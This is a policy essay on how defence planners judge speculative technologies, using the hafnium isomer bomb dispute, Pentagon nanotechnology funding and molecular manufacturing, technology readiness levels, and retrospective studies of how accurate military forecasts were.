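Collins replied that newer work in his own laboratory put the triggering energy below 20,000 electronvolts, where aluminium in the Argonne target would have blocked the X-rays. The objection was reasonable, and the team addressed it by replacing the aluminium mixture with thin layers of hafnium on beryllium, which made the experiment sensitive down to 4,000 electronvolts. *Search for x-ray induced decay of the 31-yr isomer of 178Hf* (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, 2003) again reported no triggered decay. Collins then said that the new target contained too little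 of the isomer.

A null result sets an upper limit on the strength of an effect, though it cannot prove that the effect is exactly zero. Hazi puts Argonne's limit more than 100,000 times below the strength Collins had reported. *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium* (Hartouni, 2008), a later Livermore report, compares the same two results and puts the gap at a factor of a million.

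Collins had meanwhile moved to a powerful X-ray source in Japan, where his group reported a stronger signal of four standard deviations. James Carroll, a former student who had worked on the 1998 experiment, ran his own tests with new partners and found nothing. Only Pat McDaniel, another Collins collaborator, said he had reproduced the effect, but he told Weinberger his data were too noisy to publish.

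A planner could have avoided most of this dispute by assuming Collins was right. By his own figures, about one in 600 of the X-ray photons that knocked an inner electron out of a hafnium atom also triggered a nucleus. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, calculated that recovering 2.45 million electronvolts would therefore take about 16 million electronvolts of X-rays, which ruled out a power source. A bomb would need a chain reaction, with each decay triggering others, and Herrmannsfeldt calculated that this was impossible because the gamma rays would lose too much energy in collisions with electrons.

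### What the reviewers advised

Zimmerman commissioned the first review. He thought the idea absurd, but he remembered the admiral who had sent Enrico Fermi away in 1939 when Fermi came to the Navy about uranium. Zimmerman's account, *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, lists the questions he put to JASON. He asked whether Collins had shown faster decay, what mechanism could cause it, and whether that mechanism fitted known physics. He also asked whether anyone was likely within 20 years to make useful amounts of the isomer, and whether anyone was likely in that time to trigger large numbers of nuclei together. These last two questions separated the weapon from the scientific claim, so a "no" to either would have ruled out a bomb for the time being even if Collins was right.

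In 1999, JASON's panel found the claimed result implausible and the experiment "inconclusive, at best", and said that a bomb would fizzle and scatter radioactive material. It also recommended a definitive experiment at a stronger X-ray source, which Becker's team later carried out. The review was open to criticism from Collins's supporters because it lasted one day and Collins himself never spoke to the panel, although two of his co-authors briefed it.

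IDA's 2002 review was harder to dismiss. Its staff read hundreds of papers, including Collins's, and concluded that the 1999 article was "flawed and should not have passed peer review". They still thought isomers were worth studying as basic physics, but warned against pushing for practical uses too soon. The Pentagon office that had requested the review accepted this and decided to leave isomer research to universities.

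### DARPA's eight questions

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions for testing proposals. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* states that the agency still uses them for every proposed programme. The right-hand column below lists, for each question, what officials and reviewers had said about hafnium by early 2004.

| Question | What it draws out | Hafnium |
|---|---|---|
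| What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? | A goal that an outsider can judge | Release the energy in hafnium nuclei on demand |
| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | What the idea has to beat | Ordinary explosives store far less energy per gram |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | The evidence | X-ray triggering, which Argonne had twice failed to find |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | The size of the prize | Very small bombs for buried bunkers; missile defence |
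| What are the risks? | The ways it could fail | Triggering might not exist; a chain reaction might be impossible |
| What will it cost? | The whole bill, including production | $30 million planned over two years; $30 billion to $50 billion for factories |
| How long will it take? | A date to plan around | More than 20 years, if JASON was right |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Results that would stop the work | Release more than 50 times the trigger's energy |

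These are good questions, and the last could have ended the programme quickly. But the proposer supplies the answers, and none of the eight questions is about whether anyone without a stake in the idea has seen it work. If the benefit described under the fourth question is large enough, a manager can overlook a poor answer to the third.

### How the programme won and lost its money

Martin Stickley, who had earlier supported research by some of Collins's colleagues in eastern Europe, joined DARPA as a programme manager in 2002. He did not need a request from the armed services to start the project, and DARPA had just dropped JASON, its scientific advisory group. That year's review of nuclear policy also called for new weapons against buried bunkers. Supporters argued that an isomer bomb would fall outside the treaties on nuclear testing because it neither splits nor fuses nuclei, but the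 State Department's lawyers disagreed.

DARPA gave out about $7 million in contracts, most of them to people or institutions connected with the 1998 experiment, and planned to spend $10 million in fiscal 2004 and $20 million in fiscal 2005. One of Stickley's slides showed a hand grenade five inches across with a yield of two kilotons, about a seventh that of the Hiroshima bomb. By the arithmetic above, that yield would require over six kilograms of pure isomer. The Pentagon first estimated that production would cost more than $1 billion a gram. McDaniel later claimed that $1 million a gram was possible. At that price, one grenade would cost about $6 billion.

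DARPA also set up a panel of 12 to plan production, although nobody had shown a reason to produce the isomer. Herrmannsfeldt, a member, looked up hafnium on Google, found the Argonne result and both reviews, and asked the chairman to invite the Argonne team. The chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive", so the panel heard Collins criticise the Argonne experiment with none of the team present. In August 2003 five panel members and ten other experts wrote to DARPA asking, without success, for a new review of the triggering evidence before any more work on applications.

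The pressure eventually worked. Early in 2004 DARPA set production aside and cut its two-year budget, by about half according to Physics Today and to $7 million according to Weinberger. *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004), from the American Institute of Physics, reports a later request of $4.0 million for fiscal 2005, within a $339.2 million line for tactical technology, which fits Weinberger's figure better. Weinberger's article appeared in the *Washington Post Magazine* that March, and by June both armed services committees had recommended removing the $4.0 million. The House committee told the defence secretary to end the programme, citing the failed replications and the folly of studying production first. The Senate committee wanted a smaller effort in basic research. Zimmerman writes that within months the law barred the department from spending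 money on isomers.

Some work continued at the Department of Energy, where McDaniel planned a further test. Its organisers asked critics to agree in advance that a positive result would settle the matter if the experimenters followed the critics' suggestions. Zimmerman proposed computer controls to stop the experimenters from tuning their instruments towards the answer they wanted. The organisers rejected his suggestions, and by 2007 they had published no result.

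### The fear that a rival will get there first

DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, defended the programme by writing that countries of the former Soviet Union were interested in isomer weapons and that an enemy that had them could cause unprecedented havoc. Intelligence officials had made a similar case to Zimmerman in 1999. They argued that a large, expensive Russian site whose purpose the United States did not know was probably an isomer laboratory, because Russians had shown interest in isomers. A Russian analyst could have used much the same reasoning to infer an American isomer programme from the research in Texas.

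This reasoning could justify research on any imagined weapon, because the person proposing it can make the potential harm as terrible as they like. Don Gemmell, one of the Argonne physicists, said that he would rather look for a chain reaction in sugar, which is cheap, safe to handle and about as likely to explode. A sugar bomb in Russian hands would be a catastrophe, but nobody funds research on it because everyone multiplies that harm by a probability close to zero. Planners needed to do the same calculation openly for hafnium.

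Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that a rival's isomer weapon would cost the United States $100 billion, that research would prevent the whole loss, and that in 1999 a planner gave Collins one chance in 100 of being right. If a real effect was certain to lead to a weapon, the expected loss was $1 billion, so a good replication was a bargain at a few million dollars. Suppose also that a team like Argonne's would miss a real effect one time in 20. After one null result, the chance that Collins is right falls to about one in 2,000, and after two, to about one in 40,000. The expected loss is then $2.5 million, less than DARPA's first contracts. If a real effect has only one chance in 100 of leading to a usable bomb, the expected loss is $25,000. The two Argonne experiments shared people and equipment, so the second null result should lower the estimate by less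 than this calculation assumes. A planner who found Collins's objections convincing would also lower it by less, but those objections concern targets and X-ray energies, and a third laboratory can settle them.

Nuclei behave the same way in every country, so a sound replication also shows a planner what a rival could do. Fear of surprise is therefore a good reason to test a claim, but not to start planning factories. In *Scary Things That Don't Exist*, Weinberger (2008) accepts that a first look at hafnium was reasonable, but criticises DARPA for not paying an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment.

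Weinberger gives two earlier examples of the same fear. In 1965 the Pentagon began secret research on whether microwaves affect behaviour, because the Soviet Union was beaming microwaves at the American embassy in Moscow, apparently to eavesdrop. In the late 1970s George Keegan, the former Air Force intelligence chief, warned that the Soviet Union was developing a beam weapon at a site in Kazakhstan, but the site turned out to be unrelated to beam weapons. Weinberger was looking for false alarms, so a planner cannot use her examples to estimate how often such warnings are wrong.

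### The case for funding failures

Tether told a conference in 2002 that there was "no sin in failing at DARPA", because nobody remembers the failures. His agency had also funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. If every project at such an agency succeeds, its managers are choosing work that somebody else would have funded. The $7 million at stake was also small for the Pentagon. Ivan Oelrich, a former IDA scientist, estimated that it spent about $16,000 a second, or $7 million in about seven minutes.

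Oelrich still thought hafnium failed any sensible standard, and he was right. A director who tolerates failure can decide how many projects in a hundred may go wrong, but still needs a way to choose the hundred. A project that is risky because nobody has tried it is informative even if it fails, but by 2003 hafnium was risky because well-equipped people had tried it and seen nothing. DARPA seems to have eventually taken a stricter view. According to *Superbomb* (Weinberger, 2006), the agency's director told the believers to publish in a peer-reviewed journal if they wanted more money.

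### When the experts are wrong

Sceptics also make mistakes. A Navy admiral dismissed Fermi in 1939, and expert panels have sometimes done no better. A German jet flew in August 1939, but in June 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised the Navy that a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 pounds per horsepower, against about 1.1 for an aircraft's piston engine, and was hardly feasible for aeroplanes.

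The 1940 committee had estimated what engineers could build with existing materials, and engineers did better. The case against hafnium rested on measurements and on an energy balance that came out negative even with Collins's own numbers. Fission was different again: several laboratories had confirmed it within weeks of the first reports in January 1939, so Fermi was asking the Navy to consider an effect that physicists already accepted. A planner who cannot follow the physics can still ask about these differences:

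- Has a group with nothing to gain seen the effect, using better equipment than the original?
- If the claim is true exactly as stated, does the weapon follow? Zimmerman's questions to JASON and Herrmannsfeldt's sums both tested this.
- Do the sceptics rely on a law of nature, a measurement, or a guess about engineering? A guess about engineering deserves a second opinion from people who build such things, and perhaps a seed project.
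- What result would make the proposer give up, and what result would persuade the critics? Both sides should write their answers down before the experiment.
- What is the cheapest test that could settle the matter, and has anyone asked for money to do something else first?

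## Separating the distant aim from the near-term work: nanotechnology

The hafnium dispute concerned one claim that a laboratory could test. Nanotechnology was harder to judge because the word covered two things. It became famous through a proposal for machines that would build products molecule by molecule, but nearly all the money went to research on materials and devices between 1 and 100 nanometres in size (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of ten hydrogen atoms).

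### Drexler's factories and the government's definition

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, brought the word into general use in the mid-1980s. He later called his idea *molecular manufacturing*, because by then other people were using "nanotechnology" for almost any work at that scale. Vandermolen (2006), in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, explains the three capabilities it would need:

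- *Mechanochemistry.* A tiny tool called a fabricator grips a molecule and moves it to where it should bond.
- *Exponential manufacturing.* A single fabricator would take thousands of years to make anything visible, so the first fabricators make more fabricators, which make more again.
- *Convergent assembly.* The fabricators make tiny parts, and further machines join these into larger and larger parts. If the parts double in size each time, 30 rounds are enough to go from a few atoms to a metre, because 30 doublings multiply a length by about a billion.

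Early versions of the idea relied on *assemblers*, free-floating microscopic robots that could copy themselves. They led to the fear of "grey goo", in which runaway robots consume all life on Earth. Later designs used fabricators that cannot copy themselves without outside equipment.

The American government adopted a much broader meaning. In 2000 President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the initiative, says that nanotechnology is "not one type of technology with a defined use". A molecular factory would fit the initiative's definition, but so do sunscreen, stain-resistant trousers and every modern computer chip. An official could therefore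 support nanotechnology and fund a great deal of it without having an opinion about Drexler's machines.

### What writers on security expected

Most writing about nanotechnology and war concerned Drexler's version. In the late 1990s Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland drafted a paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, on the possibility that assemblers and artificial general intelligence would arrive in the first few decades of the 21st century. A country with self-replicating factories could double its arsenal repeatedly at little cost. Rivals of roughly equal strength would then be under pressure to start building first, and perhaps to strike first.

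Gubrud did not think a race had begun, since "no one is even close". He expected one to start when assemblers seemed to be about five years' work away, and he put the cost of a serious project in the billions of dollars. Until then, without a threat as compelling as the one behind the American atomic bomb project, he thought sceptics would prevail and researchers would have to show "immediate payoffs". This last forecast described the next 25 years well.

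Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to prepare society for such technologies, gave more definite dates in *Small Matters*, a 2005 article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. She said "we absolutely have got to win this race" and predicted lighter and stronger materials within five years, followed by better uniforms, armour and sensors within 15. She expected new weapons in 15 to 30 years, including a chemical weapon that could check a person's DNA before releasing its agent.

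Vandermolen, a Navy intelligence officer, thought that a country with molecular manufacturing could build up its forces in weeks or months, and that small groups might make weapons of mass destruction. He wrote in 2006 that the technology "could be fifty years away, or it could be ten", a range too wide to be of much use in a five-year plan. He wanted the United States to begin work at once on an international body to regulate the technology, rather than on a weapons programme, because the diplomacy would take many years.

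He also argued that the idea should be taken seriously because trees already turn dirt, water and sunlight into timber. This example shows that molecular machinery can build large objects, but not that engineers can make it build whatever they choose, or do it in weeks.

### The defence share of the initiative

The Pentagon was one of the initiative's original members. *Next Generation Nanotechnology Assembly Fabrication Methods* (Jovene, 2008), an Air War College paper, lists federal spending by agency. The figures below are in millions of dollars and show actual spending, except those for 2005, which show planned spending.

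| Fiscal year | Defense Department | All agencies | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70 | 270 | 26% |
| 2001 | 125 | 465 | 27% |
| 2002 | 224 | 697 | 32% |
| 2003 | 322 | 862 | 37% |
| 2004 | 315 | 961 | 33% |
| 2005 | 276 | 982 | 28% |

From 2001 to 2005 the defence share of nanotechnology funding came to almost $1.3 billion, while over the same period the Pentagon was deciding whether to spend a few million dollars on hafnium.

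In 2002 the Army created its own centre, the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a $50 million award to improve the protection of soldiers. The institute's director, Edwin Thomas, talked of complete battle suits, very light structural materials and tiny self-assembling trusses, all within 5 to 15 years. These goals were ambitious, but none required a molecular factory.

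The field as a whole produced useful results. By 2006 biologists had modified proteins to bind to poison gas and explosives, so a single molecule could serve as a sensor. MIT researchers had engineered viruses to assemble battery components that could store three times as much energy as traditional materials, so uniforms might double as power sources. The agency totals do not show which results the Pentagon paid for. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) describes most nanotechnology products on the market as incremental improvements in performance, cost, size or weight.

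The initiative was very successful at attracting money, receiving about $20.9 billion from 2001 to 2015, with a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010. The National Law Review puts the cumulative total at more than $45 billion, including a request of over $2.2 billion for 2025. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives a lower request of $1.45 billion for 2026. Its examples of recent innovations are all materials or devices, including smart windows, flexible electronics for bandages and efficient chips for AI. In 2025 the National Academies proposed that Congress rename the initiative the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and direct it towards renewing and expanding shared laboratories and instruments.

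### Whether old research had taken a new name

Peterson thought much of the money was going to the wrong work. In 2005 she said the initiative consisted of "a bunch of professors who have renamed their old work nanotechnology". She objected that separate projects by individual scientists would never add up to the "productive molecular machine systems" she thought the military would need in 20 years. She advised the Joint Chiefs either to reorganise the initiative or to start their own.

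The budget record partly supports her. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal agencies had paid for nanoscale research for more than a decade before the initiative began. The $70 million the Pentagon spent in 2000 therefore paid for existing work. At that rate it would have spent $280 million over the next four years, but it reported $986 million. Some of the extra $706 million must have paid for new research, but officials may also have moved old projects under the new heading. Jovene's table lists $243 million in enacted defence money for 2003 but $322 million in actual spending, and the gap for 2004 is wider. The National Science Foundation's two figures for 2003 are identical. The Pentagon may have added money during the year, or it may have counted more of its projects as nanotechnology.

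The label was already being used loosely before the initiative existed. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, used "molecular nanotechnology", another name for Drexler's idea, for an international field with more than $1 billion a year in investment, though nobody was spending close to that on assemblers. By Jovene's account, governments worldwide reported only $432 million for nanotechnology of every kind in 1997. Company spending may explain some of the difference between the two totals.

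Peterson was also right that the initiative was not a systems engineering project, though it was never meant to be one. The National Research Council points out that the initiative coordinates research across government and does not itself fund scientists. Each agency funds what suits its own mission, so a goal outside every agency's mission is likely to get no funding.

Drexler made a similar complaint in an open letter to the president on the website Edge. He wrote that the short-term research was worth doing, but that it had drawn resources away from molecular machines, which he wanted to make a central priority. He added that policymakers need not defer to "narrow technical experts", since all manufacturing requires machines with moving parts. That argument shows only that a molecular factory would need molecular machines. Officials still need technical experts to judge whether anyone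 can build them.

Opponents saw no credible route to the distant aim. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, held that assemblers were impossible, and critics like him complained that talk of them frightened the public and diverted money from research with a proven record. Vandermolen replied that in 20 years nobody had produced a compelling argument that molecular manufacturing was physically impossible. He may have been right about the physics, but a planner needs more reason to fund an idea than that nobody has ruled it out.

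Lawrence Gasman, a market analyst whom AFCEA interviewed alongside Peterson, thought the threat was easy to exaggerate. He said physicists had told him that the universe would eventually end, and he did not spend much time worrying about that either. Peterson's 20 years ended in 2025. Her warning depended on a rival building molecular machine systems, and there is no sign that any country has built them.

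### The review of 2006

Congress had asked the National Research Council to decide whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, parts move about at random until they settle into a stable pattern, as water molecules do when they form ice crystals. Drexler had proposed a machine that would put each molecule in a chosen place, so the question in the law was not really about his proposal.

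In answer to Congress's question, the committee found that self-assembly already worked for materials and for simple devices such as medical sensors. It would not work by itself for very complex objects, because it has no way to correct mistakes. If each joint has one chance in 10,000 of going wrong, an object with 1,000 joints comes out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, and one with 100,000 joints about once in 22,000 attempts. Living cells and human factories avoid this problem by sorting parts and correcting errors along the way.

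The committee also chose to consider molecular manufacturing, which it found difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. The theory used accepted science, but the products it described could be built only with tools that did not yet exist. A computer model could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to make it. The National Research Council wrote that the arguments did "not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". The speed, error rate and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and neither could the best path towards them.

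The review compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and with current studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. A planner in 1903 could reasonably have taken the rocket equations seriously and still refused to pay for a launch site.

The committee still wanted researchers to identify promising directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, pick out the basic experiments on which the long-term goals depended, and propose demonstrations that would be valuable in their own right. It recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental results linked to the theory. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called this "quite good compared to previous reports".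 Advocates and sceptics could both accept the recommendations because the committee asked for evidence before a programme.

### An Air Force forecast for 2030

While this argument went on, an Air Force officer asked specialists what nanotechnology would do for military computing by 2030. *Placing US Air Force Information Technology Investment Under the "Nanoscope"* (Imwalle, 2007) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read one another's answers and then respond again. Of the 42 people Imwalle approached, 11 served on the panel and completed two rounds. They included DARPA's head of microelectronics and Ralph Merkle, a leading supporter of molecular manufacturing.

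| Forecast | The panel's view | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chip scaling ends at 22 to 32 nanometres, in five to seven years | A majority agreed | Intel dropped the flat transistor at 22 nanometres in 2012, but redesigned silicon transistors have kept shrinking |
| Computing per dollar improves 100,000-fold in 25 years | The most common estimate; 10 of 11 expected very large gains | Well behind that pace on ordinary arithmetic |
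| A fully autonomous fighter reaches the prototype stage by 2030 | 3 agreed, 8 took no position | Software has flown an F-16 in mock dogfights, and prototype uncrewed fighters have flown since 2025 |
| Self-replicating weapons are a possible surprise by 2030 | 3 agreed, 2 disagreed, 6 took no position | No sign of any |

The computing forecast required a doubling about every 18 months. Graphics cards give a rough check. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX cost $599 in 2006 and could do about 350 billion calculations a second. Its RTX 5090 cost $1,999 in 2025 and could do about 105 trillion, or roughly 90 times as many per dollar. At the forecast rate, it would have done about 4,000 times as many per dollar. The shortfall is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI software uses.

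Most of the panel thought that industry would find a successor to the silicon transistor. Manufacturers have instead changed the transistor's shape and kept using silicon. Better software has contributed more to the autonomous aircraft than any new nanoscale device has. Their chips still count as nanotechnology under the official definition, though, so a supporter of the initiative could claim the aircraft as a success for the field.

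Imwalle's list of important advances shows how easily this happens. One entry is microelectronics, "now nanoelectronics", and another is mechanical microsystems, "now nanosystems". The first new name was fair enough, because parts of a transistor had been smaller than 100 nanometres for years. Chip makers had moved into nanotechnology by continuing to make transistors smaller.

The survey offers very little on the distant aim. When asked whether the Air Force should invest in research on replicating systems, one panellist said yes, two said no and eight took no position. In the comments, one expert called artificial replicators "entirely feasible", another wrote "Nonsense", and a third did not expect them within 25 years, or perhaps even 100. The survey was about computing, so those who took no position may have thought the question outside their field. A planner should not read the result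 as a rejection by all 11 experts.

The panel mainly advised investing in autonomous sensors and computer security, where military needs go beyond commercial ones. A year later, Jovene essentially advised monitoring the field. Jovene recommended that Air Force laboratories follow progress in self-assembly, that intelligence analysts monitor foreign programmes, and that the research laboratory review the findings every year with outside academics. Jovene had found nine competing methods and no clear sign of a winner, which was a good reason not to build a large programme around one of them.

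### Funding the near part, the far part or a bridge

Near-term work in nanotechnology can be justified without the distant aim. Better armour or a better sensor can compete for money against other armour and sensors, and an official can judge it within a few years. Imwalle cautioned that the Pentagon would gain little by paying to shrink ordinary transistors, because industry already had the money and the motive to do that.

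The case for funding the distant aim directly was weak in 2006. Doing so would have meant a dedicated programme without a research plan, at a cost Gubrud put in the billions. He also thought the cost would fall steeply as general science advanced, so a country that started early would pay a great deal for a lead of a few years. That might be worth the money if a rival was close to succeeding, but none was. It was better to wait and watch, provided somebody was working on the experiments that would show when waiting had become dangerous.

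Those experiments connect the near-term work to the distant aim, and a good candidate already existed. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen atoms, then removed chosen atoms with a current from a very sharp metal tip. The bare spots could react with other chemicals while the hydrogen protected the rest. Australian researchers later used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal, as part of a project to build a quantum computer. In the Foresight Institute's *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007), J. Randall of Zyvex Labs describes a general form of the technique, in which a temporary atom or molecule keeps a site unreactive until the builder is ready to use it.

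This work had a use in quantum computing, and it could also provide the measurements that the 2006 review said were missing, such as how often an atom ends up in the wrong place and how many atoms a machine can place in an hour. Placing atoms was still extremely slow. The review estimated that if the size of the smallest feature in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, factories would be making features of atomic size by around 2046.

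DARPA has funded some of the work linking near-term nanotechnology to the distant aim. By 2006 it had co-sponsored three annual conferences on self-assembly, and in 2014 it announced Atoms to Product, a programme to join nanometre-sized pieces into parts at least a millimetre across. This approach resembles Drexler's convergent assembly, but without fabricators to make the pieces.

The project list behind a budget usually shows which of the three a government has chosen, but the total does not. Planners can first compare the list with what the same offices funded in the year before the label appeared. If old projects continue under new titles, that part of the increase pays for no new work. The definition also matters, because one based on a size range includes nearly everything, while one based on a stated function, such as building a part to an atomic design, excludes most projects.

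The most useful test is to ask whether the distant aim would be any closer if every project on the list succeeded. If not, the government has funded near-term work, as the Army did at MIT. The same test works on AI budgets that officials justify by the prospect of artificial general intelligence. A bridge project should have a named experiment and a target figure that the distant aim depends on. An official who wants one has to write that experiment into the budget, because a general increase for "nanotechnology" will mostly go to laboratories already doing something else. A far project needs a manager responsible for making the whole system work.

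## Estimating how many years away it is

In 2006 Vandermolen wrote that molecular manufacturing might be ten years away or fifty. A planner with a five-year budget needs a narrower estimate, or at least some idea of how likely the early end of that range is. Defence organisations mostly use maturity scales, which record how far engineers have got with a technology, and dated forecasts, which give the year somebody expects it to work. Officials often treat a maturity level as if it were a date.

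### The nine readiness levels

NASA began developing technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1970s to judge whether new equipment was ready to fly in space, and the Pentagon adopted a nine-level version around 2001. The table applies the scale to an electromagnetic gun for a combat vehicle. Such a gun drives a projectile along two metal rails with a very strong electric current instead of an explosive charge. The first four entries on the right are past events, and the other five would have to follow.

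| Level | What it means | Electromagnetic gun for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principle | 1820: Ampère shows that electric currents exert forces on one another |
| 2 | Somebody has worked out a use | 1910s: the French inventor André Fauchon-Villeplée designs an electric cannon |
| 3 | Experiments show that the critical part can work | 1970s: researchers in Canberra fire a three-gram projectile at almost 6 km a second |
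| 4 | Parts work together in a laboratory | 1997: engineers demonstrate a small 500-kilojoule generator for the gun |
| 5 | Parts work together in realistic conditions | A generator small enough for a vehicle powers the gun outdoors |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | A vehicle carrying the gun fires it on a test range |
| 7 | A prototype works in operational conditions | Soldiers fire it on exercise |
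| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The production version qualifies for service |
| 9 | The system has worked on real missions | A unit uses it in combat |

An official assessor might place some of these events a level higher or lower. In the United States, a major programme's technology normally has to reach level 6 before full development, when engineers design the version that factories will build. Congress put this requirement into law in 2006, but its auditors have long argued for level 7.

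None of the definitions includes a number of years. By the dates in the table, the gun took about a century to get from level 1 to level 2, about 60 years to reach level 3 and about 20 more to reach level 4. Progress then stalled. *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) reported that the gun was "still about 20 years away". The main obstacle was the generator. The Army was building a two-megajoule model, but it was too big for a combat vehicle, and the bands holding it together needed to be 1.5 to 2 times stronger. The Army hoped to demonstrate an artillery version of the gun by 2020 and field it by 2025, but it did neither.

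Ships have more room for a generator. The American Navy stopped funding its electromagnetic gun in 2021, but Japan fired one from a ship in 2023, which corresponds roughly to readiness level 7. Planners should therefore ask which use a technology's reported readiness level applies to.

The total time from idea to service also varies. General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the Army Air Forces, wrote in 1949 that an aircraft normally took five years from the designer's idea to delivery (quoted in the National Academies' *Historical Context Regarding Planning for Future Air Force Capabilities*). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) estimates that a major modern programme takes about 20 years from concept to first operational use, often after ten or more years of basic science. Some of the delay comes from funding. A working prototype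 can wait years between the money for developing a technology and the money for turning it into equipment, a gap Air Force officials call the "valley of death".

When managers treat technology readiness levels as targets, they tend to favour research that is already close to use. This was one of the National Academies' worries about the Army Research Laboratory.

Software fits the scale badly because it needs no factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Late in 2025, four AI companies released new leading models within 25 days, so a six-month assessment would have described a product its maker had already replaced.

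AI's abilities are also uneven. In a field experiment that the RAND review describes, management consultants using GPT-4 did better on tasks within its abilities and much worse on tasks outside them. The same model could be at level 9 for summarising reports and level 3 for planning an operation. An assessor also cannot rely on what users say. In a trial by the evaluator METR, experienced programmers believed that the AI tools of early 2025 had made them 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

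### Forecasts for 2020 made in the 1990s

A dated forecast at least gives planners a number of years, and Kott and Perconti tried to find out how often such forecasts are right. Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so both had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described military technology in 2020, and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study project's findings, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer.

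They took 81 statements about ground warfare from these, leaving out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and anything too vague to judge. They also removed the caveats, so "possible if the research goes well" became "will be available by 2020".

Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements, each choosing those within their own expertise. A statement earned full marks if any technologically developed country had brought such a system to level 8 by 2020, offered it for sale, or put it into service, even experimentally. Partial success earned a fraction of the marks. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

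The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 per cent) were at least half true and 59 (73 per cent) were more than half true. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 (89 per cent) that had pointed to a line of research that was still active and had made significant progress.

The forecasters did much better on information than on hardware. Statements about sensors averaged 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, but those about weapons that fire at visible targets averaged only 0.50. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) shows a similar pattern in 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computing power was already growing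 steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

### How the scoring raises the score

Some of the 81 statements were very safe. In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon forecast a laser-guided tank munition and a precision-guided mortar round. Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles from their guns since the 1980s, and Sweden had a guided mortar round in service by the mid-1990s. O'Hanlon may have meant American forces, but under a rule that counts any country, both forecasts were already true. If 20 of the statements were as safe as these, the average for the other 61 would be 0.68.

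It is also fairly safe to predict that a difficult weapon will not be ready by a given date. O'Hanlon forecast that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while Peters had imagined one on an aerial gunship. Both forecasts are on the list, and O'Hanlon's was almost certain to be right if Peters's failed.

Vagueness can also make forecasts look more accurate than they were. The vaguest statements had been removed, but many of the rest left out details, so the scientists assessing them had to guess what the author had meant, and a generous guess could count a near miss as a hit. Technologies that nobody forecast don't lower the score, which Kott and Perconti call a more profound limitation than the others.

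In an article for War on the Rocks, Kott cites an accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent and argues that decisions about military technology can and should rely on disciplined forecasting. The study supports the narrower claim that writers in the 1990s were good at naming kinds of equipment that would exist by 2020. A forecast earned the same marks whether the system appeared in 2002 or 2019, so a planner can learn little from the study about when a technology will arrive.

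Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested the predicted dates and got much lower figures. By Kott and Perconti's account, a forecast passed only if it missed the date by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. O'Hanlon's laser-guided tank munition fails under this rule because it arrived decades earlier than forecast.

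The Tauri Group, the consultancy behind this work, also did a larger study for the Pentagon. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guessing. Experts were best at predicting which events would happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about timing. But the team could not build a model that used a forecast's known features to predict whether it would come true.

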